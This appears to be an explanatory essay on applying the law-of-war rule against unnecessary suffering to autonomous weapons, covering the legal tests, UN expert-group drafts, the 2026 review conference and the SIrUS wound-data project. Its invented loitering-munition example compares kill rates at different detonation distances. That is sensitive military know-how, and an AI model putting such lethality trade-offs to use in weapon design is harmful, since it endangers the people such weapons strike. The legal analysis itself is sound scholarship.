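# Turning the ban on unnecessary suffering into requirements and tests for autonomous weapons

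## The rule against unnecessary suffering and the weapons it must now govern

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. One of its oldest rules forbids weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Because soldiers will kill and wound one another in war, this unnecessary-suffering rule forbids only the harm that military need does not require. States have based specific treaty bans on it, including bans on lasers designed to blind and on weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body.

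With most weapons, the manufacturer determines how the weapon injures people, and a soldier decides whom to fire at, when, and whether to fire again. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention, so the manufacturer settles some of the soldier's decisions in advance through the design. Engineers specify products in advance and test them against numbers, but the rule against unnecessary suffering contains none. Developers who want to comply with the rule must first turn it into requirements, and lawyers who review the weapon must understand what the test results prove.

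### Four rules and whom they protect

The unnecessary-suffering rule mainly protects fighters, since the law already prohibits attacking civilians. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret the rule, chiefly about how to weigh an injury against the military need for it. Three other rules apply alongside it in almost every attack.

Distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objectives. It protects civilians and civilian objects, though civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids attacks on fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, been captured, or become too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves.

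Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. It protects only civilians, so a strike that kills forty enemy soldiers and harms no civilians raises no question of proportionality. People often confuse this rule with the unnecessary-suffering rule because both compare harm with military gain, but the unnecessary-suffering rule concerns harm to combatants.

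Precautions are the steps attackers must take to protect civilians before and during an attack: checking what the target is, choosing a weapon and time that put fewer civilians at risk, and calling off the strike if the facts change. The treaty assigns some of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people.

Lawyers also separate a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully. A soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a war crime with a lawful rifle, whereas poison is unlawful whoever the target is. The words "of a nature to cause" mean that the unnecessary-suffering rule mostly concerns the weapon itself, although it also covers methods of warfare. The rules on proportionality and precautions concern particular attacks. The rule of distinction applies to both attacks and weapons. It forbids aiming at civilians and makes unlawful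 in itself any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific target.

An autonomous weapon is hard to fit into this division because its software determines part of how it is used. The explosive charge may be ordinary, but the software controls what it goes off next to.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what is in use

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, offers a workable definition in its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper defines these weapons by what happens after activation. Sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The system compares the readings with a target profile, the generalised pattern that it treats as a target, and a match triggers the use of force. Even a crude device such as a landmine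 fits this definition, which does not require artificial intelligence.

Autonomy in other functions does not count. If an operator picks out a particular tank on a screen and the missile then steers itself to that tank, a person has selected the target. The ICRC also distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, software that advises people on targets or attacks but does not itself apply force. The United States makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons classifies them by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated they are.

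Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against objects. The ICRC lists close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, active protection systems that do the same for vehicles, sensor-fused munitions, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. The usual targets are incoming projectiles, military radars and warships. Most of these systems operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they have caused led states to adopt treaties specifically on mines.

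The ICRC was describing general practice as of October 2025, and it warned in the same paper that swarming, AI in targeting and a widening range of targets were putting the limits under pressure. A later Reuters dispatch, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which The News International carried, describes growing alarm over lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It names no systems and does not mention whether any of them selected people as targets, so it is weak evidence that the older pattern of targets no longer holds, though it is better evidence that diplomats fear this.

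### A running example

The later steps use an invented weapon as an example. It is a small aircraft that loiters for 30 minutes over an area of 4 square kilometres and carries one small fragmentation charge, so it can attack only once. An operator chooses the area and launches the aircraft. It then compares its sensor data with its target profile and attacks when it finds a match, without anyone having to approve the strike.

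The weapon comes in two versions. Version A seeks armoured vehicles, and version B seeks armed people. They are otherwise identical, including the charge. A real manufacturer might well fit a different warhead for use against armour, but keeping the charge constant means any difference between the versions comes from the target profile and the behaviour built around it. The unnecessary-suffering rule applies to both versions because vehicles have crews.

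### The draft elements

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that regulates weapons through separate protocols. Its preamble already contains the unnecessary-suffering rule. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to work on "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

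These draft elements are the closest thing to an international specification. The 18 December version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) would prohibit the use of systems that are of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It would also prohibit use where the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For everything else it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with measures such as limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Under the text, states should carry out legal reviews and test the systems, including in realistic simulations. The text places its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals,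 "not on machines". A requirement written for version B is therefore a way for the people who build, buy and launch the aircraft to meet their legal duties, not a legal duty of the aircraft itself.

At its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group cut parts of its draft text. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in that paragraph, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The revised draft also dropped "explainable" from its list of qualities for a system, which Chile and the campaign Stop Killer Robots regretted. It kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable", which a tester can at least begin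 to measure.

The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, by then paragraph 31, drew milder criticism. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate, Russia asked to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", calling the change stylistic. The United States did not object to the substance. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba and others defended the word "prohibited", partly because they want any future instrument to ban some systems and regulate the rest. But Norway conceded that the two wordings amount to more or less the same command, and the chair agreed that the meaning would hardly change, so an engineer would derive the same requirement from either.

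Legal review caused more disagreement. Turkey never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires parties to review new weapons, so it objected to language drawn from that article. The United States rejected a clause on reviewing modifications to existing systems. That clause matters for autonomous weapons because a software update can change which targets a system selects without changing its hardware.

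The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) in EJIL: Talk!. An AFP story carried by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement to 5 September. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can, without a human operator intervening, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Two features of this wording affect how the unnecessary-suffering rule would apply.

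The paragraph's reference to loss of life fits poorly with a rule about injury. It covers both versions of the example, because a fragmentation charge can kill. It would seem to exclude a system that can only maim, although the suffering caused by that system might be exactly what the rule condemns. A speaker from Nottingham University had objected to an earlier wording on similar grounds, saying that it ranked weapons that kill above weapons that injure.

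The phrase "operating together" replaced an older one about "functionally integrated" components, and Sari doubts that the two mean the same. In a network, one sensor may spot a candidate target, a separate program may analyze the data, and whichever weapon is nearest may strike. The parts that make up the autonomous weapon could then change from one attack to the next, and equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon might need a legal review because it can supply data to one. The loose wording could also blur the line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. But it is useful because, if the weapon includes the components that select the target, one can fairly argue that its "nature" includes how its software behaves as well as the injuries its charge causes.

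The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. The first would forbid any system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. This wording comes from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and it would outlaw version B regardless of its test results. The ICRC argues for this ban because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships, but not a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Version A could be used within that limit. Neither provision was in the July draft, and during the September session Stop Killer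 Robots was still asking for later negotiations to take up the ban on anti-personnel systems.

### What the November conference decided

Many governments were ready to turn the elements into a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

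The Convention's review conference met in Geneva in November and closed early on Saturday the 21st. The News International reported that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules on a short timetable, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The conference ended with a pledge of further talks to develop rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m., it proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, leaving a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold thinks the result is worthless and urges states to pursue rules elsewhere, while the conference's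 Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement. The two accounts do not conflict on what the text commits states to do.

At the end of 2026, a developer therefore has the binding old rules and a set of non-binding draft elements to work from. The draft elements are still worth designing to because they show which properties governments expect to ask about, and because most of the relevant paragraphs restate duties that states already have.

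### From legal rule to review decision

The chain from a legal rule to an approved weapon has five links: the rule, a requirement, a test, evidence and a review decision. A requirement states what a system must do or never do, with a measure, a threshold and the evidence that would show the system meets it. "The aircraft shall avoid unnecessary suffering" is not a requirement in this sense, because no trial could show that the aircraft had failed to meet it.

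An easier rule, the duty to limit the effects of an attack, shows how the links connect. One way to meet it is to keep the weapon inside the area its operator chose. For the loitering aircraft, the requirement could be that it never detonates outside the 4 square kilometres or after the thirtieth minute, with a stated maximum failure rate and confidence level. The test would consist of flights and simulations, some with the navigation signal jammed or falsified. The ICRC points out that hacking, spoofing and deception make these systems less reliable in war than in peacetime, so success in tests without such interference would prove little. The evidence would be the logged position and time of each detonation. In the weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon, lawyers would then approve the aircraft, refuse it, or approve it for narrower conditions than its makers wanted.

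The chain can fail at any step, and success at a later step does not correct an earlier mistake. An aircraft might stay inside its box on all of a thousand flights and still be unlawful, because the requirement covers only where the charge goes off, not whom it hits or how badly. For position and time, at least, the measure is obvious, and the threshold depends on engineering and how much risk people will accept. Unnecessary suffering poses a problem earlier in the chain, because nobody can define a measure of it before settling what the injury has to be unnecessary for.

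## Choosing a legal test for unnecessary suffering

Lawyers draw at least four tests from the unnecessary-suffering rule. The tests require different data and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon, so an engineer needs to know which one the reviewing state applies before writing a requirement. Some of the disagreement comes from the rule's wording, which has changed several times since 1868.

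### The wording from 1868 to 1977

In 1868 an international military commission met in St Petersburg, at Russia's proposal, to consider banning small explosive projectiles. The ban is out of date, but lawyers still rely on the reasoning in its preamble. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and for that it is enough to disable as many men as possible. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that aim, so using them is contrary to the laws of humanity. Greenwood, in *The law of weaponry*, finds this idea already implied in the Lieber Code, the instructions that the jurist Francis Lieber prepared for United States armies in 1863.

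A conference in Brussels turned this reasoning into a draft prohibition in 1874, and the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 made it binding law in Article 23(e). The authentic French text forbids weapons apt to cause *maux superflus*, roughly "superfluous harms". English translators wrote "superfluous injury" in 1899 and "unnecessary suffering" in 1907. Meyrowitz (2021) argues in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* that these translations skewed how English-speaking lawyers read the rule, because *maux* includes needless deaths as well as pain. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, uses both English phrases and so comes closer to the French. An engineer who measures only suffering could therefore miss a violation, because a weapon that killed everyone it hit instantly and painlessly could still break the rule.

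Article 35(2) also extended the rule from weapons to "methods" of warfare. Meyrowitz takes a method to be the way armed forces use a weapon under a particular military concept or tactic. That could cover the behaviour programmed into an autonomous weapon. Lawyers who do not accept that software is part of a weapon's "nature" could then argue that the rule applies to it as a method, though this argument is untried. The ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, Rule 70 of its customary law study, surveys military manuals, legislation and official statements, and found that many states repeat the word "methods" but none gives an example of a forbidden one.

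### Intention or effect

The English text of 1907 forbids arms "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which, read naturally, refers to the designer's intention. Article 35(2) uses "of a nature to cause", which refers to the foreseeable effects of how the weapon works. Meyrowitz argues that nothing of substance changed, because the French phrases in the two treaties mean exactly the same thing. He also rejects interpretations that depend on the user's cruelty or evil intentions.

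The United States never ratified the Protocol and has stayed closer to the older wording. In answering a questionnaire on weapons reviews, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) quoted its Law of War Manual, under which the rule prohibits weapons "designed to increase" injury or suffering beyond what military necessity justifies. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by two Army lawyers after a symposium in May 2025, similarly lists as the first question for a US review whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering.

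Suppose the maker of version B, the loitering aircraft that attacks armed people, gives its explosive charge a plastic casing to save weight. Pieces of the casing lodge in survivors' bodies, and surgery is harder because X-rays cannot detect them. The treaty ban on weapons that injure mainly by undetectable fragments does not apply, because most of the wounding comes from steel fragments. A reviewer who looks only for bad intentions approves the design, since the maker wanted to save weight, but one who looks at effects has to count the harder surgery and ask what purpose it serves.

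The two readings nevertheless need much the same evidence, because a weapon's effects are usually the best clue to its designer's intent. Under the service regulations the Department described in 2017, Army developers had to report the "desired" ballistic effects of a new weapon, while Air Force staff had to report the "reasonably anticipated" ones, along with tests and computer modelling. Navy commands had to describe the weapon's impact on the human body. An engineer can prepare for a reviewer who applies either reading by recording every effect seen in trials and the reason for each design feature that contributes to it.

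### Unnecessary for what?

Harm can be unnecessary only in relation to some goal. Victory is too broad a goal, since a government can argue that almost any injury brings it closer. According to Meyrowitz, lawyers stopped using "the object of war" as the standard because its meaning can stretch indefinitely, and the treaty drafters of 1977 replaced it with a concrete or definite military advantage. For version B, the advantage might be that an armed person stops fighting.

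Engineers have no authority to choose that goal or to say how much it is worth. The staff officers who commission the weapon must do both when they describe its mission and intended use. Their judgement then has to hold for any fighter that version B finds.

**Harm without a military purpose.** According to the ICRC, states agree most widely that suffering with no military purpose breaks the rule. The book chapter *Customary Principles* similarly says that weapons normally cause suffering, and that the breach is making it worse "without corresponding military utility". To apply this test, an engineer would list the features that affect wounds, such as the mass of the charge and the size and material of the fragments, and compare trials with and without each one. A feature fails if removing it reduces injury without reducing performance. Military staff need only say whether the feature is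 useful.

This test is easy to pass, since any advantage, however small, is enough. Even broken glass in a projectile has some use, because wounds that are hard to treat occupy the enemy's surgeons. The test also fits poorly with the rule's history. Meyrowitz points out that a forbidden weapon may bring a real, sometimes decisive, advantage, and that the law requires states to give it up anyway.

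**Harm out of proportion to the advantage.** Many states therefore weigh the injury against the military gain. The ICRC cites the manuals of Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United States, among others, as well as statements by India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Under the US Law of War Manual, if the suffering brings some advantage, the weapon is unlawful only when the suffering is clearly disproportionate to the advantage the user can reasonably expect.

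For this test, an engineer would need to know how many people die, how many recover, how many stay disabled, and how uncertain those figures are. The staff would have to supply a comparable measure of the expected advantage, such as the share of fighters stopped and how quickly. Nobody has established how much advantage justifies a given amount of harm. The word "clearly" makes the extreme cases easy to decide and, in effect, means the rest are decided in favor of the weapon.

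Meyrowitz rejects weighing harm against military advantage. In his view, proportionality belongs to the rule on civilian harm, and once lawmakers have judged a kind of harm superfluous, no military advantage can justify it. This works well for weapons that states have already condemned, but for a new weapon someone still has to decide whether the harm is superfluous, and it is hard to see how they could do that without comparing the harm with something.

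**Harm that an alternative would avoid.** The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, offered a different formula for unnecessary suffering in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons: "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives" (ICJ, 1996). Harm is avoidable only if something else would have achieved the objective, so applying the formula requires a comparison with other weapons. The judges used it in one sentence, while explaining why states had banned certain weapons early on, and did not define what counts as an alternative. The opinion also does not bind states. The ICRC cites only an American military manual and a British statement as state practice that treats alternatives as part of the assessment.

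This test needs more data, since the engineer must also have injury and performance figures for each rival weapon, gathered under the same conditions. The staff supply the objective and a list of rivals their forces own or could obtain. The Court's formula does not specify how to treat a rival that injures less but costs more, works less often, or exposes friendly troops to greater danger. If no rival exists, a weapon passes however terrible the injuries it causes. Lawyers also dispute whether the comparison covers only the choice of weapon or each use of force.

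The last test, **death made inevitable**, comes from the 1868 preamble. The ICRC found support for it in the military manuals of Belgium, Ecuador and the United States and in statements by Egypt, India, Russia and Solomon Islands. This test needs no input from military staff, because on this reading no military advantage excuses a weapon that leaves its victims no chance of survival. The engineer needs the share of people who die after the weapon hits them, with the assumptions about distance, body armour and medical care stated.

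No treaty sets the percentage of victims who must die for death to count as "inevitable". Taken literally, the word means that every victim dies, which is true of hardly any weapon. The ICRC treats inevitable and serious permanent disability as a related factor, which helped bring about the ban on blinding lasers, but it gives no figure for that either.

### Version B under the four tests

Suppose engineers can program version B to detonate its charge either 5 metres or 1 metre from the person it attacks. The table gives invented results per 100 people attacked.

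| Detonation distance | Killed | Wounded and out of action | Still able to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 metre | 90 | 8 | 2 |

The charge is the same at both distances, so a reviewer who studied only the charge would see no difference. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) warns that nobody can assess a weapon without considering how its users expect to employ it.

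Both settings pass the no-purpose test. Detonating closer puts 98 people out of action instead of 85, so the extra injury achieves something.

The disproportion test is harder to apply, because putting those 13 additional people out of action means 50 additional deaths. A US reviewer would probably approve both settings, since enemy fighters are lawful targets and fragments often kill at short range. But a reviewer whose national manual lacks the word "clearly" could reject the 1-metre setting without misreading the rule.

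Under the alternatives test, the verdict depends on the objective the staff write down. If the objective is to stop at least 80 people in 100, the 1-metre setting fails because the 5-metre setting achieves the objective with far fewer deaths. If the objective is at least 95 in 100, the 5-metre setting no longer counts as an alternative, and the 1-metre setting may pass.

Even then, the staff could send a second aircraft, also set to 5 metres, against each of the 15 people still fighting. If the odds stayed the same, 6 of them would die and about 7 more would be out of action. In total, roughly 98 people would be stopped and 46 killed, against 90 killed at 1 metre. This would take 15 more aircraft and some delay, during which the fighters could shoot back. It also relies on the strong assumption that the second aircraft can tell who is still fighting. The Court's formula does not settle whether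 44 deaths are "unavoidable" when 15 more aircraft would avoid them.

The 5-metre setting passes the inevitable-death test. The 1-metre setting also passes if the test is read literally, because 10 people in 100 survive, but a reviewer who took "inevitable" to mean a death rate of 90 per cent or more would reject that setting.

The difference between intention and effect also matters here. The 1-metre setting may have come from an optimisation program that maximised the number of people put out of action, rather than from an engineer's choice. A reviewer looking for an intention to increase suffering might then find none, although anyone who read the first trial results could foresee the deaths.

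The reviewing state chooses the test, not the maker. Harm that serves no purpose is always avoidable, so a weapon that passes the alternatives test also passes the no-purpose test, but it can still fail the other two. A cautious maker could therefore write two requirements for version B: among the settings that stop at least 80 people in 100, the aircraft shall use the one with the fewest expected deaths, and it shall never use a setting whose expected death rate exceeds a stated cap. The staff should fix the figure of 80 before the trials so that they can't adjust it afterwards to suit a setting they prefer. They would have to defend the cap as a policy choice, because the law doesn't specify one.

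### Why states ban weapons by name

With so much unsettled, states have usually outlawed weapons one kind at a time. The ICJ observed that new means of combat had made specific prohibitions necessary, and listed bans or limits on explosive projectiles, expanding bullets, gases, undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons. In 1868, the parties to the St Petersburg Declaration had already reserved the right to reach a new understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" about future weapons.

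When a weapon is banned by name, nobody has to weigh the suffering it causes against its military advantage. Soldiers and inspectors only have to recognise the weapon, which requires no injury data. Meyrowitz adds that such a ban applies automatically, even in cases where the weapon would obviously cause no unnecessary suffering.

Bans on named weapons also leave states in control of what they give up. France and Russia told the Court that the general rule can make a weapon unlawful only if states choose to prohibit that weapon by treaty. Most other states set no such condition and judged the effects of nuclear weapons by the rule itself, as the Court did. Some military manuals contain an intermediate test, which is whether states have in practice refrained from using a weapon because they recognise that it causes unnecessary suffering. The ICRC collected examples of weapons that states have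 cited under the rule, from barbed lances and serrated bayonets to nuclear weapons, and found too little consensus to say that customary law prohibits them all on this basis.

The French and Russian position would leave little for weapons reviewers to do. If the unnecessary-suffering rule had no force until a treaty named the weapon, reviewers could not use it to reject a new one. Jevglevskaja notes in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most weapons in states' arsenals are covered only by general rules, which are so abstract that each state has to apply them through its own reviews.

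Existing bans mostly describe how a weapon injures, whether by poison, glass or laser light, so they don't cover version B, which injures with ordinary steel fragments. A ban that covered it would have to describe how it selects its targets, as the ICRC's proposal on systems triggered by people does. Until then, the general rule applies, because the Court held that the established principles cover weapons invented after them, and noted that no state had argued otherwise. The maker of version B therefore has to use the four existing tests, all of which require evidence of what the weapon does to a human body.

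## Measuring injury against a baseline

The SIrUS project is the only serious attempt to put numbers on the unnecessary-suffering rule. Named after the words "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", it grew out of a symposium on doctors and the effects of weapons that the ICRC held in Montreux in March 1996. Lawyers had usually started with a weapon's technology, such as a bullet's lead tip, but the SIrUS group, most of them health professionals, wanted to start with the wounds a weapon causes.

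*Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), the project report edited by the ICRC surgeon Coupland, separates the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of how it is used, and counts only those that follow foreseeably from design. For example, a buried anti-personnel mine tears off the foot or leg of whoever steps on it, wherever soldiers lay it.

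### The hospital records

The ICRC had a database of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital. Hospital records leave out people who died before they got there, so the ICRC added figures from military medical publications. Together the sources covered about fifty years of conflicts. The ICRC used them to build an injury baseline, which is the pattern of death and wounding that ordinary bullets and fragments cause.

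Surgeons compared wounds using the Red Cross wound classification, which needs no laboratory. The surgeon measures the entry and exit wounds, checks whether the cavity between them is wide enough for two fingers, and notes how badly any bone is broken. In a grade 1 wound, the entry and exit together measure less than 10 centimetres, there is no cavity that wide, and any fracture is simple. A grade 2 wound also measures less than 10 centimetres, but it has a two-finger cavity or a shattered bone because the projectile transferred more of its energy inside the body. A grade 3 wound has a two-finger cavity or a shattered bone and measures 10 centimetres or more.

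Coupland gives the grades for 8,295 patients:

| Cause | Patients | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 3,157 | 58.3% | 33.4% | 8.3% |
| Bullets | 5,138 | 45.4% | 44.7% | 9.9% |

The 95 per cent interval for grade 3 wounds is 7.3 to 9.3 per cent for fragments and 9.1 to 10.7 per cent for bullets. Hospital death rates were also similar among patients who arrived within a day of being hurt: 4.0 per cent for fragment wounds, 4.6 per cent for bullet wounds and 4.0 per cent for mine injuries. These differences could easily be due to chance. The death rate was higher for burns, with 19 deaths among 102 patients.

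These data suit their purpose, but they describe a particular population. ICRC hospitals treat civilians as well as fighters, and probably few of the patients wore body armour. The share of grade 3 wounds also depends on how quickly patients reach the hospital. Where transport is slow, many of the most severely wounded die on the way, so surgeons see a milder mix of injuries from the same weapon.

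### The four criteria of 1997

In 1997 the group proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably has any one of these effects:

- Specific harm: a particular disease, an abnormal physical or psychological state, or a permanent disability or disfigurement characteristic of the weapon.
- High mortality: more than 25 per cent of victims die in the field, or more than 5 per cent of patients die in hospital.
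- Large wounds: grade 3 on the Red Cross scale.
- No treatment: medicine has no well-recognised and proven remedy.

The specific-harm criterion covers the effects least like those of ordinary weapons. Coupland's examples include a device that causes seizures and one that causes intestinal bleeding. Victims of the second would need transfusions, and in a war zone without a safe blood bank they might get blood carrying HIV or hepatitis. A weapon that disfigured faces would also meet the criterion, since its victims would need repeated reconstructive surgery in a specialist hospital. People wounded by ordinary weapons need, on average, no more than three operations in a basic hospital.

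As worded, the large-wounds criterion would rule out every rifle, because any rifle sometimes inflicts a grade 3 wound. Coupland's explanation shows that the group meant a weapon that inflicts such wounds much more often than the roughly 10 per cent in the records.

The group then checked the criteria against weapons that states had banned, restricted or stigmatised:

| Weapon | Specific harm | High mortality | Large wounds | No treatment |
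|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | | Yes | Yes | |
| Expanding ("dum-dum") bullets | | Possibly | Yes | |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Possibly | | Possibly |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | | | Yes |
| Buried anti-personnel mines | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Burning weapons | Possibly | Yes | | |

Every row has at least one "yes", which is reassuring but not a strong test, since the group knew which weapons were notorious when it drew up the criteria. Some entries are also uncertain. Of the 890 mine patients who lost a limb, 55 (6.2 per cent) died in hospital, but the 95 per cent interval is roughly 4.8 to 8 per cent, so the true rate might be just under the 5 per cent limit. The observed rate for bullets, 4.6 per cent, is so close to the limit that an ordinary rifle could fail by chance in a small sample.

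Anti-tank weapons pose a more basic difficulty. They often kill the crew, and Coupland acknowledges that the high-mortality criterion "apparently applies", but says reviewers cannot use it there because armies need such weapons. That exception is sensible, and version A of the loitering aircraft, which attacks armoured vehicles, would depend on it. But it brings military need back into a scheme meant to work from medical facts alone. If need can excuse a high death rate among tank crews, a government will ask why it can't excuse one elsewhere.

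### The three questions of 1999

The ICRC discussed the project with government experts in May 1999 and took a revised proposal to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent that autumn. By then it was presenting the numbers as a description of ordinary weapons. Weapons that injure by explosion or projectile, and are not designed to strike a particular part of the body, had caused field mortality of no more than 22 per cent and hospital mortality of no more than 5 per cent. They had inflicted grade 3 wounds on fewer than 10 per cent of those who survived to reach hospital. Surgeons could treat most of the injuries with established methods.

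The ICRC asked states reviewing a weapon to determine whether its design would cause effects outside the baseline pattern of injury. If so, they were to ask whether its military utility outweighs those effects, and whether another lawful means could reasonably achieve the same purpose without them. These last two questions add the disproportion and alternatives tests, which the 1997 criteria had left out. A weapon that exceeded the baseline would no longer fail automatically, but its sponsors would have to justify it.

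In October 1998, the World Medical Association called on its members to endorse the project's criteria. Thirteen national medical associations and 16 other medical institutions had done so by April 1999. Their endorsement was evidence that the data were sound, but it could not establish what states had agreed to in 1899 or 1977.

### What the governments' experts rejected

The decisive meeting took place at Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland, from 29 to 31 January 2001. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists 20 participating states, including the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. These states were a highly relevant audience for a project meant to change how armies review weapons.

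McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed the army's land equipment, describes the objections in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003). Medical critics used the project's own data to attack the wound classification. The legal objection, which caused more unease, was that the criteria supplied "only half the equation" because they measured injury and ignored the military need for the weapon.

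This objection is sound against the 1997 criteria but much weaker against the three questions, since the second is about military utility. The experts also rejected the later proposals, which they had before them in an ICRC paper from January 2000. *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) concedes in a footnote that the project's specific proposals were "not broadly accepted", but does not say which part of the newer version the governments disliked. One plausible reason for the rejection is that a published baseline shifts the burden of proof. A ministry whose weapon exceeded 10 per cent would have to explain why, whereas under the rule alone it can assert that the suffering is necessary.

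The experts agreed that states should review new weapons, and that reviews should be especially rigorous when a weapon injures by unfamiliar means. They counted explosions, projectiles and burns as familiar. But familiar injuries can still be severe. Doctors know burns well, yet nearly one in five of the ICRC's burn patients died in hospital.

### What the 2006 guide kept

The thresholds disappeared after 2001, but the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, to which Coupland contributed, kept many of the medical questions. There, Lawand and colleagues suggest that reviewers of any weapon consider the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate, and whether the design causes a characteristic injury, disability or disfigurement.

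Reviewers should ask further questions about weapons that injure by means other than explosion or projectile, or whose effects differ in kind or quantity from those of existing lawful weapons. They should ask whether the developers have gathered all the relevant scientific evidence, what share of victims would die in the field and later in hospital, and whether survivors would suffer lasting changes to body or mind. They should also ask whether medical staff would recognise the injury and could treat it in a reasonably equipped facility. They should then weigh the answers together against the weapon's military purpose.

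The guide does not include the 5, 10 or 25 per cent figures. But a reviewer needs some figure for lawful weapons to tell whether another weapon's effects differ "quantitatively" from theirs, and the SIrUS data are an obvious source. An engineer can therefore use the baseline as a reference, provided the report to the reviewer does not present it as a legal limit.

The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (July 2019) reported that the ICRC planned to update the guide, after a seminar with 13 countries in Australia the year before. The ICRC's own page for the guide still describes the original and mentions no successor, so the 2006 questions on health effects are still the current ones. The ICRC is still working on weapon reviews. In April 2026 it held an expert exchange in Kyiv on reviewing weapons that many scattered developers build and modify, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of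 Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict.

### Naming the injury, or capping its risk

States have had more success banning one effect at a time. In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, and by 1867 it had a version that would also explode in a human body. The 1868 ban covers explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

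A ban of this kind does not adapt when armies change their ammunition. W. Hays Parks was for decades the Pentagon's leading lawyer on weapons. According to Adams, in *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*, Parks argued in 2006 that the 1868 ban on explosive projectiles under 400 grammes was obsolete because states were using explosive 12.7-millimetre rounds, which weigh far less. How far the surviving part of the ban applies to a small charge carried by a drone is a separate question.

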